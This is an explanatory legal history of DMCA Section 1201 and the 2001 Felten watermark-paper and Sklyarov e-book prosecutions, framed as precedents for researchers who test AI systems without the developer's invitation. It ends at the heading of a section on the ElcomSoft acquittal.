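# The Felten and Sklyarov Cases as Precedents for the Legal Protection of AI Researchers

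## The 1998 law against breaking digital locks

The Felten and Sklyarov cases are 2001 disputes over research into digital copy protection. The music industry threatened to sue Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, and his co-authors over a paper on breaking music watermarks, and the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov over software that unlocked e-books. People who test AI systems without the developer's invitation cite such cases because they fear similar treatment.

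Both disputes arose under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, when it expected films, music, software and books to move onto the internet. In the federal appeals court decision *Green v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Pillard (2024) wrote that Congress acted because copyright owners were unlikely to offer their works online without some assurance against mass piracy, and because the United States had to carry out two treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization.

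Copyright law already let owners sue people who copied their works without permission. Section 1201 of the DMCA added bans on breaking the technical measure that protects a work (circumvention) and on supplying tools for doing so (trafficking). Pillard likened the first ban to a rule against trespass and the second to a ban on dealing in lock picks.

### Acts, tools and two kinds of lock

Section 1201(a)(1) forbids the act of circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, the official text of the statute, defines circumvention as descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing such a measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in ordinary operation, a user needs some information, process or treatment, with the owner's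 authority, to reach the work. The definition does not require the measure to be hard to defeat, so a researcher gains no obvious defense by showing that a lock was weak, which is often the point of the research.

Congress delayed this ban for two years, until October 2000, so that officials could first consider exemptions. It did not delay the bans on tools.

Section 1201 distinguishes locks that control access from locks that control copying. An access control limits who can open or use a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) gives the examples of encryption on a Blu-ray disc and a password on a music streaming service. A copy control protects one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce the work or perform it publicly. The ban on circumvention itself covers only access controls, so a researcher who defeats a pure copy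 control does not violate Section 1201 by doing so, although copying the work afterwards may infringe copyright. In practice, one measure often does both jobs, as the encryption on DVDs does, and breaking it falls under the ban.

For tools the distinction matters less, because Congress banned both kinds. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools for defeating access controls and Section 1201(b) covers tools for defeating copy controls. Each forbids people to manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide or otherwise traffic in a technology, product, service, device, component or part that meets any one of three tests:

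- its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention;
- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from circumvention;
- the supplier markets it for circumvention, or knows that a partner acting in concert with the supplier does so.

A program is banned if it meets any one of the tests. A supplier whose program exists mainly to break a lock therefore cannot defend it by pointing to lawful things that buyers might do afterwards. The law also covers free programs, because "offer to the public" and "provide" include free downloads.

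A person could make fair use of a copyrighted work and still face a claim for breaking the digital lock on it. Fair use permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research, and Section 1201(c) preserves it as a defense to copyright infringement. But circumvention and trafficking are separate violations, and Pillard explained that the defenses to them draw on fair use ideas without directly adopting the fair use standard.

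### Civil claims and criminal penalties

Anyone injured by a violation may sue in federal court. The judge can issue an injunction, impound devices, order their destruction after a final judgment, and award costs and attorney's fees. The plaintiff can choose either actual damages plus the violator's profits or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of a service. If a court counted every copy as a separate product, a person who gave away 1,000 copies of a banned program could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million. The court may triple an award against someone who violates the law again within three years of a judgment. It may reduce the award for a violator who had no reason to know that the conduct was illegal, and it must waive damages for a nonprofit educational institution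 that proves it had no reason to know.

A violation is a crime only if it is also willful and committed for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offense carries a fine of up to $500,000, up to five years in prison, or both, and the maximums double for later offenses. Prosecutors have five years to bring a case. Congress exempted nonprofit libraries, archives, educational institutions and public broadcasters from the criminal provision, but did not mention the people who work for them.

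These conditions put most academic work outside the criminal provision, because it is hard to argue that a professor who publishes a finding without payment is seeking financial gain. The conditions do not, however, prevent a civil suit.

### The exceptions for research

Congress foresaw that some people would have good reasons to break locks, so it wrote several permanent exceptions into the statute. Three of them relate to technical research.

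Section 1201(f) covers reverse engineering. A person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of a program may circumvent its access control solely to find out how to make an independently created program work with it. The information must not have been readily available before, and the analysis must not infringe copyright. The person may build tools for this and share them with others, but only for interoperability. Looking for security flaws is a different purpose, so the exception does little for someone trying to show that a product is unsafe.

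Section 1201(g), on encryption research, comes closer. It protects good-faith research on flaws in encryption that guards copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained the copy lawfully, need to circumvent the encryption to do the research, have first made a good-faith effort to get authorization, and not infringe copyright or break any other law. A court also considers whether the researcher spread the findings in a way that advances knowledge or facilitates infringement, whether the researcher studies, works or has suitable training or experience in the field, and whether and when the copyright owner received notice of the results. The researcher may build a circumvention tool but may share it only with collaborators or someone who will verify the work.

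Section 1201(j) makes an exception for security testing, which it defines as accessing a computer or network solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, "with the authorization of the owner or operator". Here too, the exception applies only if the testing does not infringe copyright or break any other law, and the statute specifically names the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorized access to computers. Courts weigh factors that include whether the tester used the results solely for the security of the system's owner or operator, or shared them directly with the system's developer.

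Researchers had good reason to find these provisions too narrow. The encryption exception requires them to approach the company whose product they intend to criticize, which gives the company early warning and a chance to object. It also defines encryption as scrambling information with mathematical formulas or algorithms, so it may not cover research on other kinds of protection. The security-testing exception requires permission from whoever owns or operates the machine. Researchers can easily meet this condition when they test a device they have bought, but it is a serious obstacle when they test a service that runs on the company's own servers. The exception's factors also favor private reporting and give no express credit for public disclosure. Neither exception lifts the Section 1201(b) ban on tools for defeating copy controls. Because courts weigh several factors after the research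 has taken place, researchers cannot be certain beforehand that they will be protected.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins computer science professor who studies security flaws in widely used systems, complained in a lawsuit that the security-testing exception was "both overly narrow and vague". The U.S. Copyright Office partly agreed in its 2017 report to Congress, *Section 1201 Study*, which found the law's overall structure sound but recommended wider exceptions for security and encryption research.

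### The triennial rulemaking

Congress also set up a procedure for adding temporary exemptions. Every three years, the Copyright Office takes petitions from the public. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, consults the Commerce Department and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule. Petitioners have to show that the ban on circumvention is harming their ability to make noninfringing uses of a particular class of works, or is likely to in the next three years. According to the Librarian's most recent final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), the standard of proof is more likely than not. Officials weigh the availability of the works, including for archives and education, the ban's effect on criticism, teaching and research, the effect of circumvention on the market for the works, and any other factor the Librarian thinks appropriate.

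The procedure is slow. The 2024 rule came more than 16 months after the notice that opened the proceeding. In that time the Office handled 38 petitions to renew exemptions and 11 for new or wider ones, took three rounds of comments and held three days of hearings. Renewal has become easier, since the Office now readopts an exemption on a short sworn statement unless someone produces real evidence against it, but new exemptions still need a full case. For the current cycle, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) set a petition deadline of August 24, 2026, and the Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17* gives October 2027 to October 2030 as the term of renewed exemptions. A researcher who first discovers the need for a new exemption in late 2026 has missed the deadline and would ordinarily have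 to wait for the next cycle.

A larger limit is that the rulemaking cannot exempt tools. The Librarian can grant exemptions only from the ban in Section 1201(a)(1), and nobody may use one as a defense against a claim under any other provision. Only Congress can create new exceptions to the trafficking bans. The Librarian can therefore allow a group of people to break a lock while it remains illegal for anyone to supply them with the tools. People who can write their own software may still be able to use the exemption, but the trafficking bans also cover "manufacture", and the text does not expressly limit that word to tools the maker shares. The words "or otherwise traffic" suggest that Congress was targeting suppliers, but a cautious lawyer would not treat the wording alone as settling the point.

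Both limits affected Green's co-plaintiff, the inventor Andrew Huang. He wanted to sell a device that would bypass the protection on high-definition video so that viewers could, for instance, show a live presidential debate and a commentator's blog on one screen. The Librarian did not grant the exemptions Huang requested, and no exemption could have authorized the sale.

### From breaking a lock to selling a program

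Suppose a researcher buys an insulin pump whose software is copyrighted and encrypted, and decrypts the software to look for dangerous flaws. Decrypting it circumvents an access control, which Section 1201(a)(1) prohibits unless an exception or a temporary exemption applies. The security-testing exception may well apply because the researcher owns the pump, as long as the work breaks no other law. If the lock had only prevented copying, breaking it would not have violated Section 1201.

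The researcher then publishes a paper that describes the flaw and how the encryption failed. Section 1201 does not mention papers, so a company that objected would have to argue that a detailed explanation is a "technology" or "service" that helps people circumvent, and so falls under the trafficking bans. That argument is difficult because the statute does not change existing rights of free speech and the press, and it forbids judges to impose a prior restraint on speech that the First Amendment protects. Publication can still weaken the researcher's defense, because a court may consider how the researcher handled the findings when it decides whether an exception excused the original decryption.

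If the researcher then posts working code online for free, that is much closer to what Congress banned. If the code exists primarily to defeat the encryption, Section 1201(a)(2) may apply, as may Section 1201(b) if the encryption also prevents copying. Pillard pointed to an earlier case in which copyright owners used the trafficking ban to stop the public circulation of a program that broke DVD encryption. Academic writing can also include such code. Green planned an academic book on security research that would include "examples of code capable of bypassing security measures", according to the 2022 appeal decision in the same lawsuit, which FindLaw reproduces.

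Finally, the researcher sells a polished version of the program to other pump owners. The same trafficking provisions apply, and advertising the program as a way around the encryption would also satisfy the marketing test. The sale also shows the motive of financial gain that a criminal case requires. If prosecutors could prove that the researcher acted willfully, the penalty could reach five years in prison.

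### Chilling effects and other legal risks

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful research or publication because they fear legal or other reprisals. Discussions of the subject often conflate private threats, lawsuits, prosecutions and self-censorship, which differ considerably in seriousness. A private threat, typically a letter from a company's lawyers, costs little to send, and no judge has examined its claim. In a lawsuit, the company must argue its claim in public and a court can reject it, though the defendant may spend heavily before that happens. In a prosecution, the government brings the case and the defendant may go to prison. Self-censorship is the researcher's own response, which may follow any of these or merely a reading of the statute. It is the hardest to measure because work that nobody does leaves little trace.

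Green alleged in his complaint that fear of liability under Section 1201 had led him to "decline to investigate certain devices" and had discouraged him from telling others about vulnerabilities. As a plaintiff's own statements, these are better evidence of how one well-informed researcher read the law than of how many others held back. The courts gave Green and Huang little relief. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2022) records that the appeals court upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction. The plaintiffs later dropped the claims about their own planned activities, and in August 2024 the same court rejected their remaining argument, that the First Amendment made Section 1201 invalid for everyone.

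Researchers also face two legal risks outside copyright law. Under the CFAA of 1986, people who access a computer without authorization can face both prosecution and private lawsuits, so the law matters most when researchers test a system that runs on someone else's machines. Contracts such as software licenses and terms of service may also forbid reverse engineering or security testing, and a company can respond to a breach by suing the researcher or closing their account.

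## The SDMI challenge and the threat against Felten's paper, 2000–2002

The Felten dispute involved both contract and copyright law. Felten's team attacked the music industry's watermarks at the industry's invitation, under terms the team accepted online. The industry objected only when the team planned to publish its findings.

The invitation came from the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium that was writing standards for protecting digital music. It described itself as a forum of more than 180 companies and organizations, including record companies, electronics makers and internet service providers, according to the complaint that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2001), a digital civil liberties group, later filed for the researchers. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade group for the major labels, was a founding member.

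SDMI wanted music players to refuse songs that people had probably copied without permission. People who shared songs online usually compressed them first, which discards some of the sound. A player that found a watermark in a song could therefore check for signs of compression and reject the file if it found them. Such a system can use a robust watermark, which survives compression and shows that the song is protected, and a fragile one, which compression damages, so that the damage indicates the song was compressed. SDMI released little technical information. In *Reading Between the Lines*, the paper at the center of the dispute, Craver, McGregor and colleagues partly inferred this design from SDMI's call for proposals.

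### The public challenge

On September 6, 2000, SDMI published an open letter that asked the public to "crack" its candidate technologies. The challenge ran from September 15 to October 8 and covered six technologies. Four of them (A, B, C and F) were watermarks. The other two (D and E) were meant to stop people from separating a song from its CD.

For each watermark, SDMI supplied three two-minute clips: a song without the watermark, the same song with it, and a different song with it. Entrants had to alter the third clip so that a detector no longer found the watermark but the music still sounded the same. They submitted their attempts to an automated online test, which SDMI called an oracle, and learned whether they had passed. They had no documentation and no access to the software that inserted or detected the watermarks. Craver and colleagues pointed out that a real infringer would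 have more resources and would presumably not keep to the three-week limit.

SDMI offered $10,000 for each technology, to be split among everyone who defeated it with a distinct attack. To collect, entrants had to hand over their intellectual property in the attack and promise not to disclose any details. The click-through agreement did not require entrants who declined the money to sign anything further or give up any rights. Felten's team declined the money so that it could publish.

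Other terms were less favorable to the team. SDMI gave permission only to attack the supplied clips during the challenge and prohibited any other use of them. It also reserved everyone's rights under the DMCA for "any acts not expressly authorized by this Agreement". SDMI did not state whether entrants who declined the prize could publish their results.

### How the team removed a watermark

For Technology A, the researchers began by subtracting the unmarked version of the song from the marked one. This told them little, because the process had also slowly shifted the timing of the sound waves, which hid any other difference. They then compared the two versions by frequency. They cut the clips into short frames and applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sound into its component frequencies. If O is the original at a given frequency and W is the watermarked version, the change that the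 watermarking made is the ratio

H = W / O

The researchers divided the third clip by H, frame by frame, and converted the result back into sound. They had measured how the process changed the first song, and this step reversed that change in the second. The oracle accepted the result, although the team did not yet know what the hidden signal was.

To find out, they plotted H for frames lasting one-fiftieth of a second. The plot rippled regularly between about 8 and 16 kilohertz, which is typical of an echo, because a delayed copy of a sound strengthens some frequencies and weakens others at regular intervals. The watermark consisted of pairs of very short echoes. Their delays jumped between six values, from about 0.5 to 1.75 milliseconds, in a pattern that seemed to repeat every 16 frames. The researchers took this pattern to be the scheme's secret key. Some echoes added to the sound and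 others subtracted from it, in an order that did not repeat with the delays. The team suspected that this order carried the hidden message, but did not work out what the message meant.

A patent search identified Verance, a watermarking firm, as the likely owner of the echo scheme. A company that had since become part of Verance held a 1999 patent describing a similar scheme.

The researchers defeated the other watermarks with simpler methods. Technology B left narrow gaps in the sound near 2,800 and 3,500 hertz, and they filled these with random values. Technology C added short bursts around 1,350 hertz, which they either filtered out or moved by shifting the pitch of the whole song by about a quarter tone. For Technology F, they stretched and squeezed the song's timing by at most 0.6 milliseconds. The oracle accepted their attacks on all four watermarks.

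They made less progress with the other two technologies. Technology D added a very quiet track to each CD to authenticate it. The team found that this track held only 16 bits, so an attacker with a working player could try all 65,536 possibilities. They could not confirm this, because the oracle rejected even SDMI's own correct examples and SDMI never repaired it. They did not attempt Technology E, for which SDMI had supplied no music. In the complaint, EFF counted five successful attacks, including the one on D, but Craver and colleagues claimed success outright only against the four watermarks.

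SDMI disputed even those four, arguing that the team's methods made the music sound poor, according to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*. It eventually acknowledged two successful attacks without naming the attackers. Craver and colleagues reported that their attacks on Technology C had passed SDMI's later "golden ear" listening tests, but they did not report this for the others. They were confident they could refine the attacks with more watermarked music. The team therefore had good evidence that it had removed all four marks, but weaker evidence that a careful listener would never notice a loss of sound quality.

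### The letter of April 9, 2001

The team's paper passed peer review at the Information Hiding Workshop, an academic conference set for late April 2001 in Pittsburgh. Joseph Winograd, Verance's chief technology officer, asked for an advance copy, and Felten sent one on March 31. Winograd, who had already alerted SDMI, replied on April 6 that the paper contained "unnecessarily detailed information", such as exact frequencies, which he thought would mainly help people defeat the technology.

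Three days later, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, a senior vice president of RIAA and the secretary of the SDMI Foundation. It was on RIAA letterhead, but Oppenheim signed it for SDMI. He copied it to the workshop's program chair, the commanding officer of the Navy laboratory where the chair worked, Princeton's general counsel and the head of Felten's department. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) made two legal arguments.

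One of Oppenheim's arguments was that publication would breach the click-through agreement. He said that SDMI had allowed entrants to attack only the supplied clips, and that publication would encourage other people to attack commercial music with the same watermarks, including the Verance watermark already in use on DVD-Audio discs. But the agreement explicitly required secrecy only from people who took the prize. The team had not attacked any music outside the challenge, so Oppenheim's argument treated helping others to do so as equivalent to doing it.

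Oppenheim's other argument relied on the DMCA. SDMI had reserved its DMCA rights for anything it had not expressly authorized, and it had not expressly authorized disclosure, so disclosure "could be the subject of a DMCA action". But reserving a legal right does not create one, so SDMI would still have had to show that publishing the paper violated the DMCA. Oppenheim did not identify a provision that it would violate.

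Oppenheim accepted that the team's motives appeared scientific and invited the researchers to discuss how they could share the academic parts of their work. In the meantime, he urged them to withdraw the paper, have it removed from the workshop's materials "and destroyed", and avoid discussing it in public.

Verance's representatives supplied the missing legal theory in a conference call on April 23. According to *Plaintiffs' Brief in Opposition to RIAA, SMDI And Verance's Motion To Dismiss* (Tien, Scarselli and Barber, 2001), the company's lead outside lawyer said that a description in an academic paper could itself be a "technology" under the DMCA, and Verance's chairman, also a lawyer, said that merely submitting the paper had broken the law. This is the researchers' account, and it relies on a sworn declaration by Rice University's general counsel. Wendy Seltzer, a fellow at Harvard's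 Berkman Center, told Computerworld that holding the researchers liable seemed "far fetched", but that "a judge might decide otherwise".

### The withdrawal

While the lawyers argued, Winograd and Felten discussed changes to the paper. On April 17, Winograd sent 25 requests, some to delete whole passages and diagrams. More than half concerned technologies that, as far as the team knew, did not belong to Verance. EFF later said in the complaint that no respectable conference would have accepted the paper with these changes.

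On April 19, the workshop's program chair told the researchers that they could not present the paper without a written agreement from everyone involved. The program committee reversed that decision on April 24, so the researchers had the workshop's permission to present when they withdrew the paper on April 26.

In a statement read to the workshop that day, Felten (2001) said that RIAA, SDMI and Verance had threatened to sue the authors, their employers and the conference organizers. He called litigation "costly, time-consuming, and uncertain, regardless of the merits". Among the employers, Rice University had hired outside lawyers, and the co-author Drew Dean said that Xerox, where he worked, was making it increasingly clear that it did not want the team to go ahead.

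After the withdrawal, Oppenheim (2001) stated in *A Copy of the Letter Professor Felten Received from the RIAA* that SDMI had never intended to take legal action. Oppenheim said SDMI had sent the letter out of an obligation to the companies that had submitted their watermarks for testing. The statement left Felten and those companies to resolve the matter and did not commit Verance to anything.

### *Felten v. RIAA*

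On June 6, 2001, eight of the paper's nine authors sued RIAA, SDMI, Verance and Attorney General John Ashcroft in federal court in New Jersey. USENIX, a computing association that had accepted a revised version of the paper for its August security symposium, joined them as a plaintiff. Because USENIX earned money from its conferences, it feared that prosecutors could treat publication as a crime committed for financial gain.

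The plaintiffs asked for a declaratory judgment that the paper and two related works by co-author Min Wu did not violate the DMCA or the click-through agreement. Such a judgment would settle their rights before anyone sued them. They also asked the court to rule that applying the DMCA to scientific publication, including computer code, violated the First Amendment. In an amended complaint, they added the argument that Congress had no constitutional power to pass the law. They sought injunctions against lawsuits and prosecution, but no damages.

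In *Statement by RIAA's Cary Sherman*, Sherman (2001) called the researchers' suit "inexplicable", since RIAA had repeatedly said that it did not intend to sue. EFF (2001) replied that such statements had begun only after the researchers gave way, and that Verance had never indicated that it would allow publication. Verance gave that assurance on June 18. Three days later, lawyers for RIAA (2001) told the judge that neither RIAA nor SDMI would sue over the papers named in the complaint.

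These promises did not cover future work, but EFF was not seeking broader promises. Its lawyer Cindy Cohn explained in *Code-Breakers Go to Court* (2001) that scientists should not have to ask the industry for permission each time they publish. The two sides drafted a joint statement repeating the assurances about the named papers. However, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001) records that the industry refused to sign it unless the researchers dropped the case.

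Meanwhile, Craver, Wu and colleagues published their analysis, *Reading Between the Lines*, at the USENIX symposium in Washington in August 2001. Felten presented it on the Wednesday evening in a crowded hotel auditorium, according to a news report quoted in *SDMI Code-Breaker Speaks Freely*.

The government's position was more favorable to researchers than Verance's had been. In a brief of November 8, 2001, the Department of Justice (2001) argued that the DMCA did not cover the plaintiffs' work. The trafficking bans apply to technology "primarily designed" for circumvention, and the department distinguished a program's capabilities from its author's purpose. It argued that although the plaintiffs' programs could defeat protection, the plaintiffs had written and published them to advance science and strengthen it.

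The department qualified this position in a footnote, saying that academic work is not automatically immune and that the department remained free to decide what anyone's real purpose was. It also defended its decision not to promise that it would never prosecute. Its brief relied on how the researchers had designed and marketed their programs. The brief did not discuss the statute's other test, whether a program has more than a limited commercial purpose apart from circumvention, which a research program might well fail. The department also could not speak for private companies, which bring their own civil suits.

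### The dismissal and the decision not to appeal

On November 28, 2001, Judge Garrett Brown of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the case from the bench. He ruled that there was no "case or controversy", which the Constitution requires for a federal court to act, because the industry had repeatedly said it would not sue and the government had not threatened to prosecute. He refused to speculate about papers that had not yet been written, and he held that researchers could not sue just because they felt deterred from publishing, unless their fear was objectively reasonable. Brown also thought the pending charges against Sklyarov were irrelevant because they involved a program on sale to the public.

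The plaintiffs had compared themselves to Galileo. Brown instead compared them to "modern day Don Quixotes feeling threatened by windmills" and suggested that they take their complaint to Congress.

In *Judge Denies Scientists' Free Speech Rights* (2001), EFF complained that the judge had heard less than 25 minutes of debate, and announced an appeal. The researchers decided against it. In EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), issued on February 6, Felten said that they would have preferred an enforceable ruling but would take the government and the industry at their word. Schoen's *More on the decision not to appeal the Felten case* (2002) forwarded a message from Cohn, who said that the clients had made the decision and EFF supported it. Cohn added that the law should protect all researchers, "not just those at big institutions".

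### How much harm the threat did

The industry could fairly say that the dispute ended well for the researchers. Felten presented the paper less than four months after withdrawing it, and nobody sued or prosecuted the team. While the paper was withdrawn, Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reported that a full copy was available online. Webster (2001), in *JulienStern.org*, noted that in January 2001 a second team had posted a detailed analysis of one of its own attacks.

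The threat made the authors withdraw a peer-reviewed paper that the workshop had accepted. Brown emphasized that Oppenheim had never written "we are going to sue you", but also noted that RIAA and SDMI had themselves called the response "far too strong and threatening". Lawyers at two universities spent many hours on the matter. The threat also affected work that the industry had not mentioned. Wu took a dissertation chapter off the internet, and her adviser, Bede Liu, tried to withdraw a second conference paper, but the organizers had already burned it onto CDs.

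The evidence for a lasting effect on the team is weaker. The Justice Department pointed out that Wu later signed a contract to publish the same chapter in a book. Felten had presented a detailed account of a working attack while claiming to be afraid to write a general article for *Scientific American*. His lawyer explained that the magazine paid its authors, which might make the criminal provision apply, but the department reasonably argued that the team's fears did not closely match the legal risk.

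The threat delayed publication for a short time, and the team overcame it with the help of university lawyers, EFF and a second conference willing to publish the paper. A researcher without that help might have given up after receiving the same letter.

### Questions the court left open

Because Brown dismissed the case for lack of a live dispute, the court never decided whether a scientific paper can be a "technology" under the DMCA, interpreted the click-through agreement, or ruled on the First Amendment claims. Brown said the plaintiffs' conduct was "clearly not covered by the Act" while explaining why they had no reason to fear prosecution, but this remark was not a ruling that would protect them or anyone else in a later case.

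Whether the researchers could legally publish computer code remained the hardest question. When Brown asked what they still had not published, their lawyer, Gino Scarselli, named Tiny Warp, a program they had used against Technology F and filed with the court under seal. Scarselli conceded that nobody had threatened to sue over it, but argued that the DMCA "absolutely" prohibited its publication. The version of the paper on Princeton's website now includes a short program for the attack on Technology F, but the court never considered whether publishing such a program was legal.

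## The Sklyarov arrest and the ElcomSoft trial, 2001–2002

Unlike Felten's team, which gave its research away, the Moscow software company ElcomSoft sold its program, the Advanced eBook Processor, online for $99. The program removed publishers' restrictions from electronic books, and it led to what the U.S. Attorney's Office called the first indictment under the DMCA. Dmitry Sklyarov was an ElcomSoft employee and a doctoral student who researched code-breaking. He said in a deposition that he had written about 80 percent of the program, according to *ElcomSoft Jury to Hear Final Arguments*.

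### What the Advanced eBook Processor did

Adobe, the California company that created the PDF format, gave away a program called the eBook Reader for reading encrypted books, which customers bought from online shops such as Amazon. Each book came with an electronic voucher that tied it to the computer that downloaded it. The publisher also chose whether the customer could copy text, print pages, lend the book to another computer on the same network or have software read it aloud, as Judge Ronald Whyte (2002) explained in *United States v. Elcom Ltd*, his main ruling in the case.

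ElcomSoft's program converted such a book into an ordinary PDF file with none of these limits. Customers could then read it on a second computer, print it, back it up or, if they were blind, use speech software. They could also send copies to strangers. ElcomSoft maintained that the program worked only on books that the user had lawfully bought. Adobe was worried about the converted file. Its product manager told the FBI that one purchase was enough to create a "naked file" that anyone could read without paying, according to Special Agent Daniel O'Connell's affidavit (2001) in *Criminal Complaint, U.S. v. Sklyarov*. Both claims could be true, since a program can require a lawful purchase and still make unlawful copying easy.

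ElcomSoft said on its website that it had set the price at $99 to discourage piracy. Most e-books cost $10 to $30, so the price might deter someone who wanted one free book, but not someone who planned to unlock and distribute many.

Anyone could download a free version from a server in Chicago and unlock about a tenth of a book. To unlock whole books, customers paid RegNow, a payment company in Washington State, and ElcomSoft sent them a registration key. Soon after the arrest, Publishers Weekly reported fewer than 10 sales. Out-Law News' *Jury acquits Russian developers in landmark copyright case* later put the total at 25.

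### The talk at DEF CON

Sklyarov traveled to Las Vegas in July 2001 to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference. His slides, ElcomSoft's *eBooks security* (2001), covered several companies' products, which shared a basic weakness. Before a PDF viewer displayed a protected document, a plug-in called a security handler checked whether the user was allowed to open it and, if so, gave the viewer the decryption key. However elaborate the check was, the key ended up on the user's computer, where another program could capture it.

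Several products also had cruder faults. One publisher, whose documents cost about $3,000 a copy, made customers plug in a hardware device but encrypted every document with the same key and left that key readable inside the software. FileOpen, which Adobe had selected as a security partner, also used a single key in one version. The next version varied the key but stored everything needed to calculate it in the document. SoftLock's eight-character passwords had an effective length of only 24 bits, or about 16.8 million combinations, and Sklyarov estimated that a 450-megahertz processor could find the right one in 30 hours. Adobe's Acrobat Reader was supposed to load only approved plug-ins, but it checked only part of each file, so an attacker could alter the rest.

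The findings mattered to publishers who relied on these products. By 2003, ElcomSoft's managing director, Vladimir Katalov, had his own quarrel with Adobe. He complained in *Adobe Acrobat and PDF security* (2003) that new software still contained a serious flaw that the talk had described.

### From Adobe's complaint to Sklyarov's release

ElcomSoft put the program on sale on June 20, 2001. On June 25, Adobe's anti-piracy team gave the company five days to withdraw it. By the next day, Adobe had already asked ElcomSoft's internet provider to shut down the website, bought a copy of the program and met O'Connell. On June 28 it complained to RegNow, and ElcomSoft asked RegNow to stop the sales. Around the same time, according to Information Today, Adobe changed its software to block the program and ElcomSoft released a new version that got around the change.

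O'Connell's complaint is dated July 7, a week before the conference. It named Sklyarov and not the company, apparently because the program's opening screen listed him as the copyright holder. ElcomSoft's president, Alexander Katalov, protested in an EFF press release that Sklyarov was only one of the programmers who worked on the software.

Sklyarov spoke on the last day of the conference, according to Computerworld's *Russian arrested for alleged DMCA violations*. The FBI arrested him at his hotel on July 16 as he was leaving for Russia. A court in Las Vegas denied him bail, and officials moved him to Oklahoma City and then to San Jose. Koksharova (2020), writing for ElcomSoft in *Defending Americans' Right to Decrypt*, recalled that the jail at first told the consulate it was not holding him.

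Protesters demonstrated in 23 cities, including outside Adobe's headquarters. On July 23, Adobe joined EFF in calling for Sklyarov's release. Adobe's general counsel, Colleen Pouliot, still supported the DMCA but said that prosecuting "this individual in this particular case" did not serve the parties or the industry. Although Adobe could start an investigation, it could not end the prosecution, and prosecutors declined to drop the case when they met with EFF on July 27. Sklyarov left jail on August 6 on $50,000 bail, on condition that he stay in Northern California.

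On August 28, a grand jury indicted Sklyarov and ElcomSoft on five counts, which the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2001) sets out:

- one count of conspiracy to traffic in a circumvention program;
- two counts of trafficking in a program primarily designed for circumvention;
- two counts of trafficking in a program marketed for circumvention.

For each kind of trafficking, one count covered the offer to the public from June 20 to July 15 and the other covered a single sale in Northern California on June 26. The date, place and price of that sale match Adobe's test purchase. None of the counts mentioned the talk. EFF (2002) calculated that Sklyarov faced up to 25 years in prison and $2.25 million in fines.

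On December 13, 2001, Sklyarov reached an agreement with prosecutors, and he never stood trial. He promised to testify in the case against ElcomSoft, and they let him go home and agreed to drop the charges against him eventually. He had spent three weeks in custody and five months in the United States.

### ElcomSoft's constitutional arguments

ElcomSoft fought the charges alone. It argued that an American court had no jurisdiction over a Russian company whose product was legal in Russia. Whyte rejected the argument on March 27, 2002, in *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment*. He did not need to decide whether the DMCA applies abroad, because ElcomSoft had offered the program from a server in the United States, sold it to a buyer in California and collected payment through an American company.

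Whyte rejected the remaining challenges on May 8. ElcomSoft had argued that the law was too vague to enforce. Prosecutors had brought the trafficking charges under Section 1201(b), which bans tools for defeating copy controls, but Congress had left the act of defeating them legal to preserve fair use. ElcomSoft reasoned that Congress must therefore have meant to ban only tools intended for infringement, and that nobody could tell from the text which tools those were.

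Whyte found no such uncertainty, because he read the text as banning all circumvention tools, whatever their users planned to do with them. He accepted the awkward result that a reader may break the copy control on an e-book to make fair use of it, but nobody may sell the reader a program for doing so. Whyte called this "part of the sacrifice Congress was willing to make" to prevent piracy and promote online commerce.

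Whyte accepted more of the free speech argument. In *Gov't Opp. to Motions to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2002), the U.S. government maintained that ElcomSoft was selling a product and that object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is not speech. Whyte disagreed on both points, reasoning that a ban on selling newspapers would also restrict speech and that code expresses ideas even if few people can read it. But he held that Congress had targeted what the code does, not the ideas it conveys. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law may restrict some speech if it serves a substantial interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. He thought the ban met this test because piracy had spread even though infringement was already illegal, and he doubted that the government could find and prosecute infringers all over the world.

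ElcomSoft also argued that the ban eliminated fair use and let publishers lock up books that were out of copyright. Whyte answered that readers could still quote an e-book by retyping the passage, and that fair use does not guarantee the most convenient method. He compared a locked edition of Shakespeare to one printed on paper that is hard to photocopy. The publisher controls that edition but gains no rights over the plays. This reasoning works better for a critic who wants to quote a paragraph than for a blind reader who needs speech software. Whyte also held that Congress could pass the law under its power to regulate commerce.

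Whyte's ruling gave researchers some support by recognizing code as speech. It was in tension with the Justice Department's argument in the Felten case, which relied on the researchers' scientific purpose, but both positions could stand because Whyte was considering the purposes of a program's users, not a scientist's purpose in writing it. However, he described the ban broadly, as covering any device that bypasses a restriction on copying, and a company could quote that language against a researcher who published working code. Other courts did not have to follow his ruling.

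### The acquittal

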